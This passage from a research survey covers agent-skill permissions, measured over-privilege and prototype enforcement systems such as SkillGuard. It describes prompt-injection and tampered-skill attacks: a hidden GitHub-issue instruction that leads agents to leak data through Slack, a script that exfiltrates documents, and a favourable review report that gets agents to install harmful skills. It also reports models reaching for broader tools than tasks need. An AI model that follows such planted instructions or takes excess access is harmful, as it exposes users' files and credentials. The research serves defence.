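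The sandbox also recorded behavior that came from the agent rather than the skill. Most runs had no control run without the skill for comparison. Where there was one, the agent always used the shell and read environment variables in it. Across the whole study, shell use and environment reads were each recorded for 518 listings. A second Claude model did the static analysis for exactly 518 listings, so both counts may partly reflect how the researchers ran one batch.

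In the sandbox, 91 of the skills with a tool list used a capability that the researchers could compare with the list, and 54 of these used one that the list omitted. This only weakly supports the finding that the lists are inaccurate, because some of those uses may have been the agent's own doing.

The researchers used a scanner built and operated by Metano Labs, which employs three of them. They had no external ground truth to check it against. When they scanned 89 listings again, 84% received the same verdict. They also read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat. That is good evidence that the scan missed few malicious skills, but it doesn't test the capability estimates behind the 59%.

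### Why the rates can't be compared

BIV's 80% and Pandey and colleagues' 59% aren't directly comparable. BIV includes every skill, because it treats the description as a declaration, and it counts both capabilities that are used but not declared and those that are declared but not used. Pandey and colleagues compared only skills with a tool list, and their 59% counts only omissions from that list.

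Three other studies defined the comparison differently. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, treated the whole of `SKILL.md` as the declaration and checked the code for security-relevant behaviour that the file did not declare. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, used a language model to classify passages as promises or implementation, regardless of where they appeared. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, looked for contradictions between a skill's documents, code and required environment. They excluded undocumented capabilities because they considered them typically harmless, although Wu and colleagues consider those capabilities the main risk.

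| Study | What counts as the declaration | Skills or lists with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (BIV) | Metadata, including the description | 80.0% of 49,943 skills |
| Fan and colleagues | Any of the skill's documents | 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub |
| Pandey and colleagues | The `allowed-tools` list | 59% of 770 lists, counting omissions only |
| Meng and colleagues | Any passage that promises something | 51.8% of ClawHub's 500 most downloaded skills |
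| He and colleagues | The whole of `SKILL.md` | 9.4% of 4,556 skills with code |

These scans could treat the same skill differently. A hypothetical skill is described as "Summarises sales reports", but the instructions in its `SKILL.md` say to upload each summary to the company's dashboard. A script does the upload, and the header lists no tools. BIV would report undeclared network access because the description doesn't mention an upload. He et al. would probably find no fault because the instructions do mention it. Pandey et al. would leave the skill out of their comparison because it lists no tools.

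Meng and colleagues ran an adapted version of He and colleagues' checker on their own collection. The checker found 2 of the 259 ClawHub skills Meng's team had judged inconsistent. It was built to find only undeclared security-relevant behaviour, but most of the faults in the collection were of other kinds.

### Text that is both claim and behaviour

Unlike an Android app's description, a skill's text affects what the software does, because the agent reads it and acts on it. In the sales example, the sentence about the dashboard both describes the behavior to a reader and causes the agent to carry it out.

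Instructions in `SKILL.md` can be classified as declarations or as behaviour, but both choices have a serious flaw. If the whole file counts as a declaration, an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger's server counts as disclosure, so the skill passes a consistency check. If instructions count only as behaviour, an author who openly explains an upload in the instructions but not in the description still gets a mismatch. BIV takes the second approach and partly compensates by searching separately for threatening instructions.

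Meng and colleagues allow a passage to be both a promise about what the skill can do and part of its implementation. The instruction "Run the synchronization script and upload its result" is implementation, while an example command that shows a supported option is a promise. Their system links related passages and code into one graph of promises and one of implementation, then looks for parts of each graph that conflict with the other or have no counterpart in it.

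The full system found 87% of the inconsistent ClawHub skills. When the researchers replaced this sorting with a simple division by file type, the share fell to 80%. On a separate set of packages designed to test attacks, the same change lowered it from 98% to 78%. The full system located only 58% of the exact faults that human reviewers had marked, and many of its errors came from failing to match passages about the same thing.

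Access that is excessive for one task may be necessary for another, which *SkillScope* calls "task-conditioned over-privilege". Even a correct classification therefore doesn't show whether a skill has too much access.

### What permission to use a shell covers

With shell access alone, an agent can read a file, delete it or send it to another computer. Android has separate permissions for contacts and the microphone, and a shell command run inside an app has only that app's permissions. An agent's shell, however, normally has the user's own access unless a sandbox or permission rule limits it.

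A skill's `allowed-tools` list may contain only `Bash` while its script downloads a file. Whether the list covers the download depends on how the checker interprets `Bash`. If `Bash` means only "can run commands", the list under-declares because it omits network access. If it means everything a command can do, the list covers the download, but also deleting files and many other things the skill never does. The second reading is closer to what the user has allowed, but it makes almost every such list an over-declaration.

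A narrower entry, such as `Bash(git status *)`, gives a reviewer more information. Many authors don't write entries this specific, or can't because their skills run scripts that start other programs. In the scientific library, 94 of the 100 tool lists include a shell, so a shell entry does little to help a reviewer tell those skills apart.

### Whether skills reverse the mobile pattern

Pandey and colleagues argue that skills "invert the classic result" from mobile apps, browser extensions and voice assistants. They say developers on those platforms mostly asked for more access than they needed, whereas skill authors mostly declare less than their skills can do. They attribute the difference to enforcement.

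The reasoning is sound for permission lists. An Android developer who omits a needed permission soon notices that a feature doesn't work and adds it, whereas an omission from `allowed-tools` can remain indefinitely. A checker that compares Android permissions with code will therefore find many unneeded requests, but hardly any code that successfully uses protected data without requesting permission.

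When mobile developers described their apps' access in prose, which no system enforced, they often left permissions unexplained. In the AutoCog study, human readers found no reason in the description for 56% of the permissions they judged. The evidence from voice assistants is similar. Pandey and colleagues cite Edu and colleagues' study of Alexa skills as an example of over-request, but that study mainly measured permissions that privacy policies failed to explain. The relevant difference is therefore between enforced and unenforced declarations, both of which exist on phones.

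The evidence from skills themselves is also mixed. Under-declaration is more common than over-declaration in Pandey and colleagues' sample, but most of it comes from ClawHub. In BIV's results, it is more common only among skills with code. Meng and colleagues found the opposite balance. Of the 442 faults in their collection, which included the attack-test packages, 218 were promises that the skill didn't implement, 183 were conflicts, and 41 were undeclared behaviour. Some of these faults concern ordinary features, such as the default format of an exported file, and a missing feature isn't a request for access. Their result therefore doesn't refute the claim about permissions, but it shows that skill authors also often promise features they don't implement.

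None of these studies tests whether enforcement is the cause. A test would need tool lists written for an agent that blocks every unlisted tool. Skill authors would then have the same reason as Android developers to list any tool they might need, and over-requests could become common again.

### What a user can learn from the text

A user who can't rely on a permission list has to judge a skill by reading it. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined whether 878 cybersecurity skills on GitHub gave readers enough information to form a reasonable expectation of them. A program searched each `SKILL.md` for headings and phrases that indicated four kinds of information.

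| Information | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| What the skill works from, such as inputs, tools or prerequisites | 92.1% |
| What it produces | 63.0% |
| What it doesn't cover | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If the four elements occurred independently, about 50 skills would have had all of them, but only 20 did. Large collections often follow a template, which might explain why the same elements are missing together.

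The program looked for cues such as a heading called "Limitations", but a skill's text can have that heading with nothing useful under it, or explain the skill's limits clearly in other words. Wen didn't check the program's results against human coding or test readers' understanding. None of the four categories directly measures whether the text discloses the skill's access to data, so a skill could meet all of them without mentioning that it uploads the user's files.

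Wen looked more closely at six skills for detecting suspicious network traffic and tried to plan a first test of each from the text alone. One skill included sample output, which was enough to plan a test. For the other five, Wen had to read the code to find details such as the command to run, the input format or the fields in the result. Many people who install a skill can't read code, particularly if they want the skill for a job they don't know how to do themselves.

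## What skills and agents do when they run

A skill may need certain access for one request but not for another, so researchers have run skills on many different requests and removed individual actions to see whether the task still succeeds. They have also given models a choice between narrow and powerful tools.

### One action, two requests

*SkillScope* illustrates task-conditioned over-privilege with repo-assistant, a skill for analysing code repositories. One user asks it to include details of the local environment in its analysis and to synchronise the report. Another asks only for a local summary of risky recent changes.

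| Action | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect recent changes | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Write a report | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Collect information from the user's machine | Legitimate | Excessive |
| Send the report to a preset address | Legitimate | Excessive |

Even the first request is open to dispute, because "details of the local environment" might cover the operating system but not the secret keys that environment files often contain.

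*SkillScope* classes an action as over-privileged if it fails either of two tests, authorisation and necessity. A request authorises a sensitive action only if it covers the operation, the source of the data, the destination and any side effects. An action is unnecessary if the agent still carries out the essential steps and meets the user's goal without it, even if the output is not identical.

In the notation used earlier, needed access (N) now varies with the request, so the same skill can have nothing in A − N for one user and several items for another.

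The removal test can label useful steps unnecessary. If a skill backs up a file before editing it, the edit succeeds without the backup, so the test counts a sensible precaution as unnecessary. If two steps fetch the same data, the task still succeeds if you remove either one, so the test counts both as unnecessary although the agent needs one of them.

### Running a skill with an action removed

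The *SkillScope* system automates this test:

1. It turns the skill into a graph. Each action becomes a node with an operation and an object, such as (send, report). Links record the order of steps, the conditions on them, the data they pass on, and the points where an instruction starts a script or uses its result.
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared functions. It sets aside actions that clearly fit and keeps the rest as suspects, including any whose status depends on the request.
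3. For each path through the graph that reaches a suspect, a model writes a user request that should trigger it. If the task needs files, the system creates simple ones, such as a toy repository.
4. An agent carries out the request in a sandbox, then does so again without the suspect action. To remove an action, the system deletes the instruction or makes the relevant function return immediately.
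5. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did the job.

The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, 100 of which had excessive actions. The system found 95 of those and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It was less accurate at judging whether a particular action was excessive for a particular request. It wrongly flagged 33 of 230 legitimate cases (14%) and missed 35 of 507 excessive ones (7%).

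*SkillScope* checked 68,312 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%). This is far below BIV's 80%, but *SkillScope* counts only sensitive actions that an agent carried out and that failed one of the two tests, not every mismatch between a skill's description and its content.

The 9.6% is uncertain too. If the system wrongly flagged 6% of harmless skills here as well, about 3,900 of its 6,590 findings would be false. But the researchers reviewed 300 of the findings and estimated that 94% were valid. The 6% error rate and the 94% estimate can't both be right for the same population of skills. The harmless skills in the labelled set may have been unusually hard to classify, since the researchers chose the set to cover operations such as network access and running commands. The reviewers also saw the system's own explanation, which may have made them more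 likely to agree with it.

The system confirmed excessive access in 7,033 of the 16,743 requests it generated, or 42%. It wrote these requests specifically to reach suspect actions, so the same rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary requests.

### Making an action conditional

Deleting every flagged action would break skills for people who need those actions. In a test of this approach, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks.

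*SkillScope* instead rewrites the skill to make the action conditional. One real skill, deep-work, tracks work sessions and draws a chart, but its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram. In the rewritten version, the agent should send the report only if the user explicitly asked. If the action is in a script, the system splits the script into parts and adds instructions for when to run each one.

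With these conditions, agents completed all 249 tasks, and the number of excessive actions, counted separately for each request, fell from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills also worked in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, where they prevented 86–90% of the excessive actions. These tests appear to have reused the requests from which the system derived its conditions, so results may be worse on new requests. The conditions are also only text, so a model decides whether each one applies, and the researchers report that agents sometimes overlooked a condition in a long, complicated skill.

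### Choosing between narrow and broad tools

An agent can also use more privilege than a task needs even when the skill's author has done nothing wrong. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the least powerful option that will do the job, using 60 skills and 174 tools created for email, online shopping and files. These covered five levels of privilege, from viewing basic information to bulk administration. The broader options could often do the work of the narrower ones with fewer inputs.

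In the first task, the model had to choose one of 20 skills from their short descriptions for each of 600 requests. In the second, which had 1,543 requests, the model received a skill's full instructions, including its limits, and a list of all the tools for that setting, and had to name the tools it would use. The prompts did not mention least privilege, and the researchers never ran the chosen tools.

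In one case, the user wanted a count of unread emails, a search for newsletters and a list of folders. The assigned skill allowed only basic information about one folder at a time. The suitable counting tool required a folder and an account as inputs, but the model chose `inbox_summary()`, which needs no inputs and covers the whole mailbox.

Wording had a large effect. The table gives the lowest and highest failure rates among the ten models.

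| Task | Kind of request | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a skill | Makes the necessary access clear | 3–17% |
| | Suggests a wider scope than it needs | 75–87% |
| | Uses a verb with several meanings | 33–62% |
| | Sounds as if it calls for full control | 18–41% |
| Choose tools | Makes the necessary tools clear | 5–51% |
| | A broader tool would need fewer inputs | 75–98% |
| | Mentions several targets | 12–68% |
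| | Is close to the skill's stated limits | 71–96% |

These failures include empty and unreadable answers. GPT-5.5 failed 51.2% of the time when choosing a skill, but it chose too powerful a skill only 30.5% of the time (calculated from the results for each setting), the lowest rate of the ten. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 52.7%.

The rates for choosing tools are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues count an answer as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside the expected set, even one with no more power than the expected tools. In the shopping tasks, no model matched the expected set more than 2.2% of the time, and flaws in the expected set may explain this as much as errors by the models.

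Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one example, a user asks for a high-priority email, but the tool that the skill allows can't set a priority. The researchers count the more powerful tool as excessive because they consider the priority optional, but that tool could be necessary under the removal test in *SkillScope*. The model could only return a list of tools, so it couldn't explain the problem or ask the user.

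### Why another test found much lower rates

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models a similar choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the whole job. The narrow tools could return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. A model failed if, within five turns, it used a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones.

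Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both studies. Its failure rate here was about 3%, calculated from the published breakdown. In FORTIS, it chose an overly powerful skill 40% of the time and went beyond the expected tools 56% of the time. The studies' designs probably explain much of this gap. Yang and colleagues removed scenarios whose wording made the powerful tools look preferable, while Li and colleagues deliberately made broader options more convenient. None of these figures is a general rate for the model, and a skill's author can influence the result by how they describe a tool.

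Other models did worse even with neutral wording. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but six of the 11 models exceeded 30%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 64.9%.

Errors led to many of the failures. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. A connection error is no evidence that the task needs more access, though some people might consider it reasonable to try something else after two narrow tools fail.

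Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower its failure rate. After this training, one small model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so after errors. Training on choices between tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27.0%.

The newest models in FORTIS included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Yang and colleagues used somewhat older ones. Neither study covers later models such as Claude Opus 5, which Guo and colleagues tested for disclosing private information. Newer models may do better, but Li and colleagues found that results did not steadily improve as models became more capable. GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on every kind of request, although Claude Opus 4.7 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

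### What a check before installation can miss

The model decides what to do while a skill runs, so the access the skill uses (A) isn't fixed. On the clearest tool-choice requests in FORTIS, Gemini 3 Flash failed 4.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 failed 50.9% of the time with the same skill documents. A marketplace's test result could therefore become outdated when users switch to a new model, even if nobody edits the skill.

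A test run records only one of these sets. If an action occurs in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A single run has a 90% chance of missing an action that occurs in one run in ten, and five runs have a 59% chance of missing it. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance below 5%. Most skills in Pandey and colleagues' sandbox tests ran only once.

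Repeating the same request won't reveal an action that only a different request triggers. *SkillScope* varies the requests, but in its large survey it generated only about two for each skill with a suspect action. It also compares one ordinary run with one altered run, so a difference could be due to chance rather than to the missing action. *SkillScope* acknowledges that variation between runs may affect its results.

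The sandbox can also change what the agent does. A test in which every connection works won't reveal whether the agent switches to a more powerful tool after an error. If the sandbox blocks the network, it may cause errors that a user would rarely encounter and make the agent look worse than it is.

Static analysis can list access that no test triggered, but it can't determine how often an agent will use that access or whether the user's request will justify it. A check before installation can therefore warn that a skill might send a report elsewhere, but judging whether it should send a particular report requires knowing what the user asked for.

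### Permitted actions that combine

The excess may also lie in the data passed between two legitimate actions, such as reading a file and sending an email. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and sends all of it, including the card number and security code. The excess is

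data sent − (data the user meant to send ∪ data the task needs)

A permission list would not reveal this excess sharing, because the task requires both tools. The tools' code would not reveal it either, because the model decides what to copy from one to the other. Lin and colleagues built test agents from 6,675 real tools and wrote requests to trigger chains in which one tool reads data and a later one sends it out. They found excess data in 57% of the chains. The records contained sensitive details that the requests didn't call for, so the 57% is the share of chains that can leak, not how often users' requests lead to leaks.

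The two actions may also come from skills by different authors. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,587 skills from popular GitHub projects and found one that retrieves past conversations and another that posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. Each does what its author intended. A user who installs both has not agreed to send old conversations to Slack, even if the agent's settings allow every command involved.

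The researchers tested whether an attacker could exploit the pair. They hid an instruction in a GitHub issue that the agent had supposedly read in an earlier session. The instruction was to send information through Slack. After retrieving that session, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. The shell commands were pre-approved, so the transfer went through without an approval prompt. At GPT-5.2-Codex's observed rate, a tester who tried the attack five times would have a 40% chance of seeing it fail every time.

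*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such combinations cause harm without hidden instructions. In 150 cases, one skill could only find things, such as files or devices, and another could change them. A trial counted as harmful if the agent used the second skill to change what the first had found. This happened in 1.4% of trials on average when only the second skill was available, and in 33.6% when the agent had both skills and an ordinary request that didn't tell it to connect them.

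Results varied widely around the average, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The low rate for single skills is partly a result of the test's design, since a skill that can only search can't change anything. The comparison shows that reviewing skills separately would miss the risk, but it doesn't measure how common such pairs are among the skills people install. Gandhi and colleagues confirmed only two risky combinations in their set of 1,587 skills.

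A model that resists one kind of skill combination may be vulnerable to another. In a second test, Xie and colleagues asked agents to install a harmful skill, with or without a favourable report from a separate review skill. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill every time it had the report, but never without it. Across five models, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% without the report to 83.9% with it.

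A marketplace can't review every combination in advance, because it doesn't know what else each user has installed. Even twenty skills form 380 ordered pairs, plus longer chains. A scanner on the user's computer only has to check the skills installed there. Gandhi and colleagues built one that looks for ways data or decisions could pass between those skills. In a test adapted from Xie and colleagues' cases, its fixed rules found 55% of the risky sets with no false alarms. When a language model suggested further links and another step checked them, the scanner found 95%, with false alarms on 2.4% of the safe sets. It needed the language model to detect the Slack combination, because those two skills share no file and neither mentions the other.

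### Skills with fixed scripts

Some skills leave the model much less to decide. For example, a skill's only instruction might be to run a script that turns a spreadsheet into a chart. The script reads the chosen file, saves an image, makes no network calls and starts no other programs. A reviewer can tell from the code that the script won't send the spreadsheet anywhere, whatever the user asks, so running it on many different requests would add little. The agent could still send the file with its own tools, independently of the script.

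A calendar tool is similarly predictable if it accepts only a date and uses a read-only OAuth token, but less so if it also accepts free text.

Like BIV, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner follows data through a script to sensitive operations such as shell commands and outgoing requests. It can follow data across functions and files. Independent analysts confirmed 14 of the 17 problems this check reported in the GitHub skills. The scanner's fixed checks together took a median of 0.04 seconds per skill.

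On 556 labelled skills, those fixed checks found 68% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 28% of the safe ones. When a language model then reviewed the flagged skills, false alarms fell to 2% and the detection rate hardly changed. Most of these skills were unsafe whatever the user asked, so the test doesn't measure how well static analysis detects access that is excessive only for some requests.

*SkillScope* provides a more direct comparison between reading a skill's files and running it. When the researchers replaced its test runs with a language model's judgement, the system found 82 of the 100 skills with excessive actions, down from 95, and wrongly flagged 25 of the 100 harmless skills, up from 6. Reading the files was enough to find most of the problem skills, and running the skills reduced false alarms more than it increased detections.

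In the survey of 68,312 skills, 77% of those with confirmed excess had it only in their written instructions, so code analysis alone would have found much less of it.

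## Prototype permission systems for agent skills

Skills have no equivalent of the enforced permission list in an Android app's manifest. Several researchers and companies have tried to add one that the skill's author writes and the agent's software enforces. One research team has tested its system against malicious skills. Most of the other attempts are proposals, or features with no published tests.

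### SkillGuard's manifest

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a manifest file modelled on Android's. Each entry names a capability, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB` (sending data to a website), and sets whether the system allows it, denies it or asks the user. An entry can also limit the capability, for example to files in the current project folder.

The vocabulary covers 21 kinds of protected object:

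| Group | Protected objects |
|---|---|
| Storage | Files |
| Code repository | Source code, commits |
| Network | Web pages, external services |
| Execution | Containers, processes, interactive programming sessions |
| Hardware | Camera, microphone, screen, input devices |
| System | Shell settings, environment variables, scheduled jobs, software packages |
| Secrets | Passwords, keys and other credentials |
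| Agent ecosystem | Tools, sub-agents, text loaded into the model's context, the agent's own policy settings |

The last group has no close equivalent on a phone. A skill needs permission to load outside text into the model's context, because that text can change what the agent does next.

To test the vocabulary, the researchers read 1,260 skills from skillsmp, 20 from each of its 63 categories. They found explicit instructions to act on a particular resource in 784 of them. They recorded 1,408 resources in total, and all but one fitted the vocabulary. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because vocabulary categories like "files" and "external services" are very broad.

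For the security tests, two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand. They read the original, safe version of each skill and could run it to see how it worked. The manifests contained 171 entries, an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 distinct skills behind the 50 test cases.

In a marketplace, the skill's author would presumably write the manifest, so a malicious author could declare whatever access the attack needed. The tests therefore represent a narrower threat, in which someone tampers with a skill after an honest person has written its manifest.

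### How SkillGuard checks a tool call

SkillGuard uses hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. It therefore needs no changes to the agent itself. In one test case, an attacker adds a step to a skill for editing Word documents. The new step tells the agent to run `file_backup.py`, which sends the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard handles it as follows:

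1. At the start of the session, it loads a default policy. When the agent loads the skill, it adds the skill's declared permissions to the session's list.
2. The agent proposes a shell command to run the script, and a hook intercepts the call.
3. SkillGuard uses a table to translate the agent's name for the tool into a capability, here running a shell command. Each agent needs its own table because agents name their tools differently.
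4. It looks for that capability in the session's list and checks any constraints.
5. One shell command can do many things, so a language model reads the command and the script and infers which lower-level capabilities they need. Here it finds `POST_WEB`.
6. SkillGuard checks those capabilities too. The manifest doesn't declare `POST_WEB`, so it blocks the command.

SkillGuard also blocks the command if the analysis in step 5 fails. That step provides much more detail than an `allowed-tools` list containing only `Bash`, but it makes enforcement depend partly on how well a model analyzes code. Pan and colleagues don't measure its accuracy separately.

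When an entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. The original constraints still apply if the user allows it for the session. Pan and colleagues write in one passage that undeclared capabilities trigger a user prompt, but in another that SkillGuard blocks them. In the experiments, SkillGuard blocked them.

The check uses one list for the whole session, which includes the declarations of every skill loaded so far. A skill that did not declare network access could therefore apparently use the access another skill declared.

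### SkillGuard's results

The 50 test cases came from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing an attack. The malicious instruction is obvious in some versions and blends in with the rest of the skill in others. The researchers approved every declared permission automatically, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the attack succeeded and whether the user's task did. The table shows results without and then with SkillGuard.

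| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 93% → 93% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 98% → 78% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 71% → 71% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard prevented about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In Claude Code, it stopped only one attack of each kind, because few had succeeded without it.

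All of the lost tasks came from Codex, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease, which probably understates a loss of one task in five. They suggest that some manifests left out access that Codex legitimately needed. They measured task completion only on skills with blended attacks, so the effect on clean skills is unknown.

The agents used 24.7% more tokens on average with SkillGuard. Average run time rose from 190 to 365 seconds in Codex and from 258 to 343 seconds in Gemini CLI. It fell from 338 to 193 seconds in Claude Code because the agent tended to stop after SkillGuard blocked something.

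Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately had. One was an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address, which SkillGuard had no basis for blocking because the email skill's manifest allowed sending. Another was an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires the same file access as any other edit. In both cases A − D is empty, and the fault is in A − N.

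### Verification levels

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each skill's manifest also record how thoroughly someone has checked the skill. That level of checking determines when the agent must ask a person before taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file from a remote server.

| Level | Evidence | When the agent asks a person |
|---|---|---|
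| Unverified | None | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has signed a statement that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside those capabilities |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents told to be destructive | As for declared, with an automatic check of the log during the session |
| Formal | A computer can check a proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for tested |

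Every skill starts as unverified, even if its author has signed it, because a signature shows who endorsed the skill, not how it behaves. Nobody can raise a skill's verification level during a session, and any change to the skill requires a new check. Like Pan and colleagues, Metere is inconsistent about undeclared actions, writing in one passage that the system refuses them and in another that it refers them for approval.

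To reach the tested level, a skill must pass a comparison after each round of testing:

changes found in the files = changes logged as approved and carried out

A mismatch in either direction is a failure. Metere tested this comparison in 27,000 simulated runs. The comparison detected all 21,600 planted faults, such as a change made without approval or a log entry for something that never happened, and raised no false alarms in the other 5,400 runs. The faults were exactly the four kinds that the comparison is designed to catch.

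This shows that the comparison can verify a log, but it provides little evidence about whether a skill is safe. The simulated agents tried to delete and overwrite files, every request was approved, and all the runs without planted faults passed. A destructive skill could also pass if the system logged each deletion. Much therefore depends on the reviewer's signed statement, even at the tested level. Metere acknowledges that the comparison misses harmful content written to an approved file, as well as data that an agent reads and leaks.

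In a second experiment, Metere sent 9,724 requests, about half of them adversarial, through the open-source version of the system, which also scans for sensitive data. This version blocked 76.3% of the adversarial requests and 0.0% of the legitimate ones. A fuller version that also monitors behaviour blocked 80.2% and 0.6%, respectively. Neither experiment assigned levels to real skills or measured how many prompts the levels would save.

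### What can be proved about a skill

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how a skill could reach the formal level. The aim is to prove that A lies within D, whatever the user asks and whatever the model does. The paper gives one method for scripts, another for the model's tool calls, and a third that searches for errors in the log.

An analyser can work out a script's possible effects without running it. It uses summaries in place of real values, such as "any address ending in example.com", and produces a set Ê(p) that includes everything the script p could do. If E(p) is what the script can really do, then

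E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D

proves that the script has no undeclared effects. The analyser may list effects that can't really happen, so some harmless scripts will fail. If a script generates code as it runs, or starts a program that nobody has analysed, the analyser must assume that it could do anything, and the proof fails.

Metere's worked example is a skill that summarises web pages. It declared two capabilities, fetching pages and reading saved copies. The analysis showed that its script also saved the copies, so the skill's author would have to declare that capability or change the script.

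The second method restricts the runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Its only entry point accepts a call e if

cap(e) ∈ D

where cap(e) is the capability that the call needs. The model can still request anything, but an undeclared call never reaches the operating system. The proof doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour. It does assume that the runtime is correct and offers no other route.

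The third method searches every sequence of calls up to a fixed length for a change that the log doesn't explain. With n declared capabilities and K calls, there are (n + 1)ᴷ sequences, or about 214 million for ten capabilities and eight calls. The worked example uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to cover 100 calls. Metere's published code instead checks sequences one by one, so covering 100 calls with the example's three capabilities would require checking 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences.

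When analysing scripts, the published code also falls short of the theory. It searches for text patterns, so it could miss a network call written in an unusual way. It passes its 53 tests, but they can't prove that it finds every possible effect. A stronger analyser could replace it.

The formal definition is also slightly too strong. Metere counts every capability the model requests, including requests that the runtime refuses, but no runtime can stop a model from requesting something undeclared. The methods can at most prove the narrower and more useful claim that no undeclared action is carried out.

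None of this can prove how a model will interpret a paragraph of instructions. Suppose a skill tells the agent to "include any background the reader will need, then upload the report". One model might attach last month's figures, and another might attach customer complaints with names and addresses. Both use the same declared capabilities, so the proof holds in both cases. Proving that A − D is empty does not show that A − N is empty. The model could also reveal private data in an ordinary reply, without making a tool call.

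### Proposed fields and current agents

The shared format for skills still doesn't support a manifest like SkillGuard's. In September 2026, grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* reported that the specification offered no portable way to limit which files a skill's code may read, which processes it may start or which hosts it may contact. The *Agent Skills specification* lets skill authors add custom entries under `metadata`, but these don't restrict anything.

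Proposals to add permission, credential and environment fields had not changed this by then. According to GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, people make these proposals in a GitHub discussion thread, and Anthropic, which created the specification, still controls it. Users have also asked individual companies for similar changes. One *Feature request* on OpenAI's forum proposes that ChatGPT skills declare their permitted domains and the secrets they need.

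Agents that follow the common format differ in how they treat its one tool list, `allowed-tools`. Claude Code uses it to skip permission prompts. According to *Skills*, Mistral's documentation for its coding agent Vibe, Vibe reads the field but doesn't enforce it.

Docker's agent does enforce the field in some cases. According to Docker's *Skills*, a skill can run as a separate sub-agent with access only to the listed tools. But the skill's author chooses whether to run it this way and whether to include a list, and without a list the sub-agent inherits all the main agent's tools. The feature helps careful authors prevent accidents, but a malicious author can leave it out. The list contains only tool names, so it can't limit where a permitted tool sends data.

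OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has come closer to phone-style permissions. A code change titled *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata* lets a skill declare permissions in an extra settings file. A later change, described in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, uses that declaration to choose the sandbox for the skill's scripts. Tests added to OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* in February 2026 check that the limits still apply when Codex reuses an earlier approval. A skill that declares no permissions gets the session's ordinary access, so it cannot request the least access by leaving the list empty.

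It is unclear whether skill authors can rely on this. As of April 2026, OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes the same settings file but lists only settings for appearance, rules for invoking the skill and tool dependencies. The permission profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions* are part of the user's configuration and limit the session, whichever skill is active.

The Hermes Agent documentation page *creating skills* explains that the agent automatically passes the environment variables a skill declares into its sandbox. Declaring a variable is therefore enough to get access to it, so a skill could obtain a password it doesn't need. Atlassian's *RFC-137-A* proposes packaging skills inside apps whose manifests list the scopes that their tools require, such as reading Jira work items.

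Among these agents, none documents an enforced list of the files, destinations and credentials available to each skill.

### Where a report may be sent

Suppose a skill writes a weekly sales report and uploads it to the company's dashboard. With a syntax adapted from an illustration by grith, which sells software for restricting agents, its manifest might include:

```yaml
requested-permissions:
  filesystem:
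    read:
      - '${workspace}/sales/**'
  network:
    connect:
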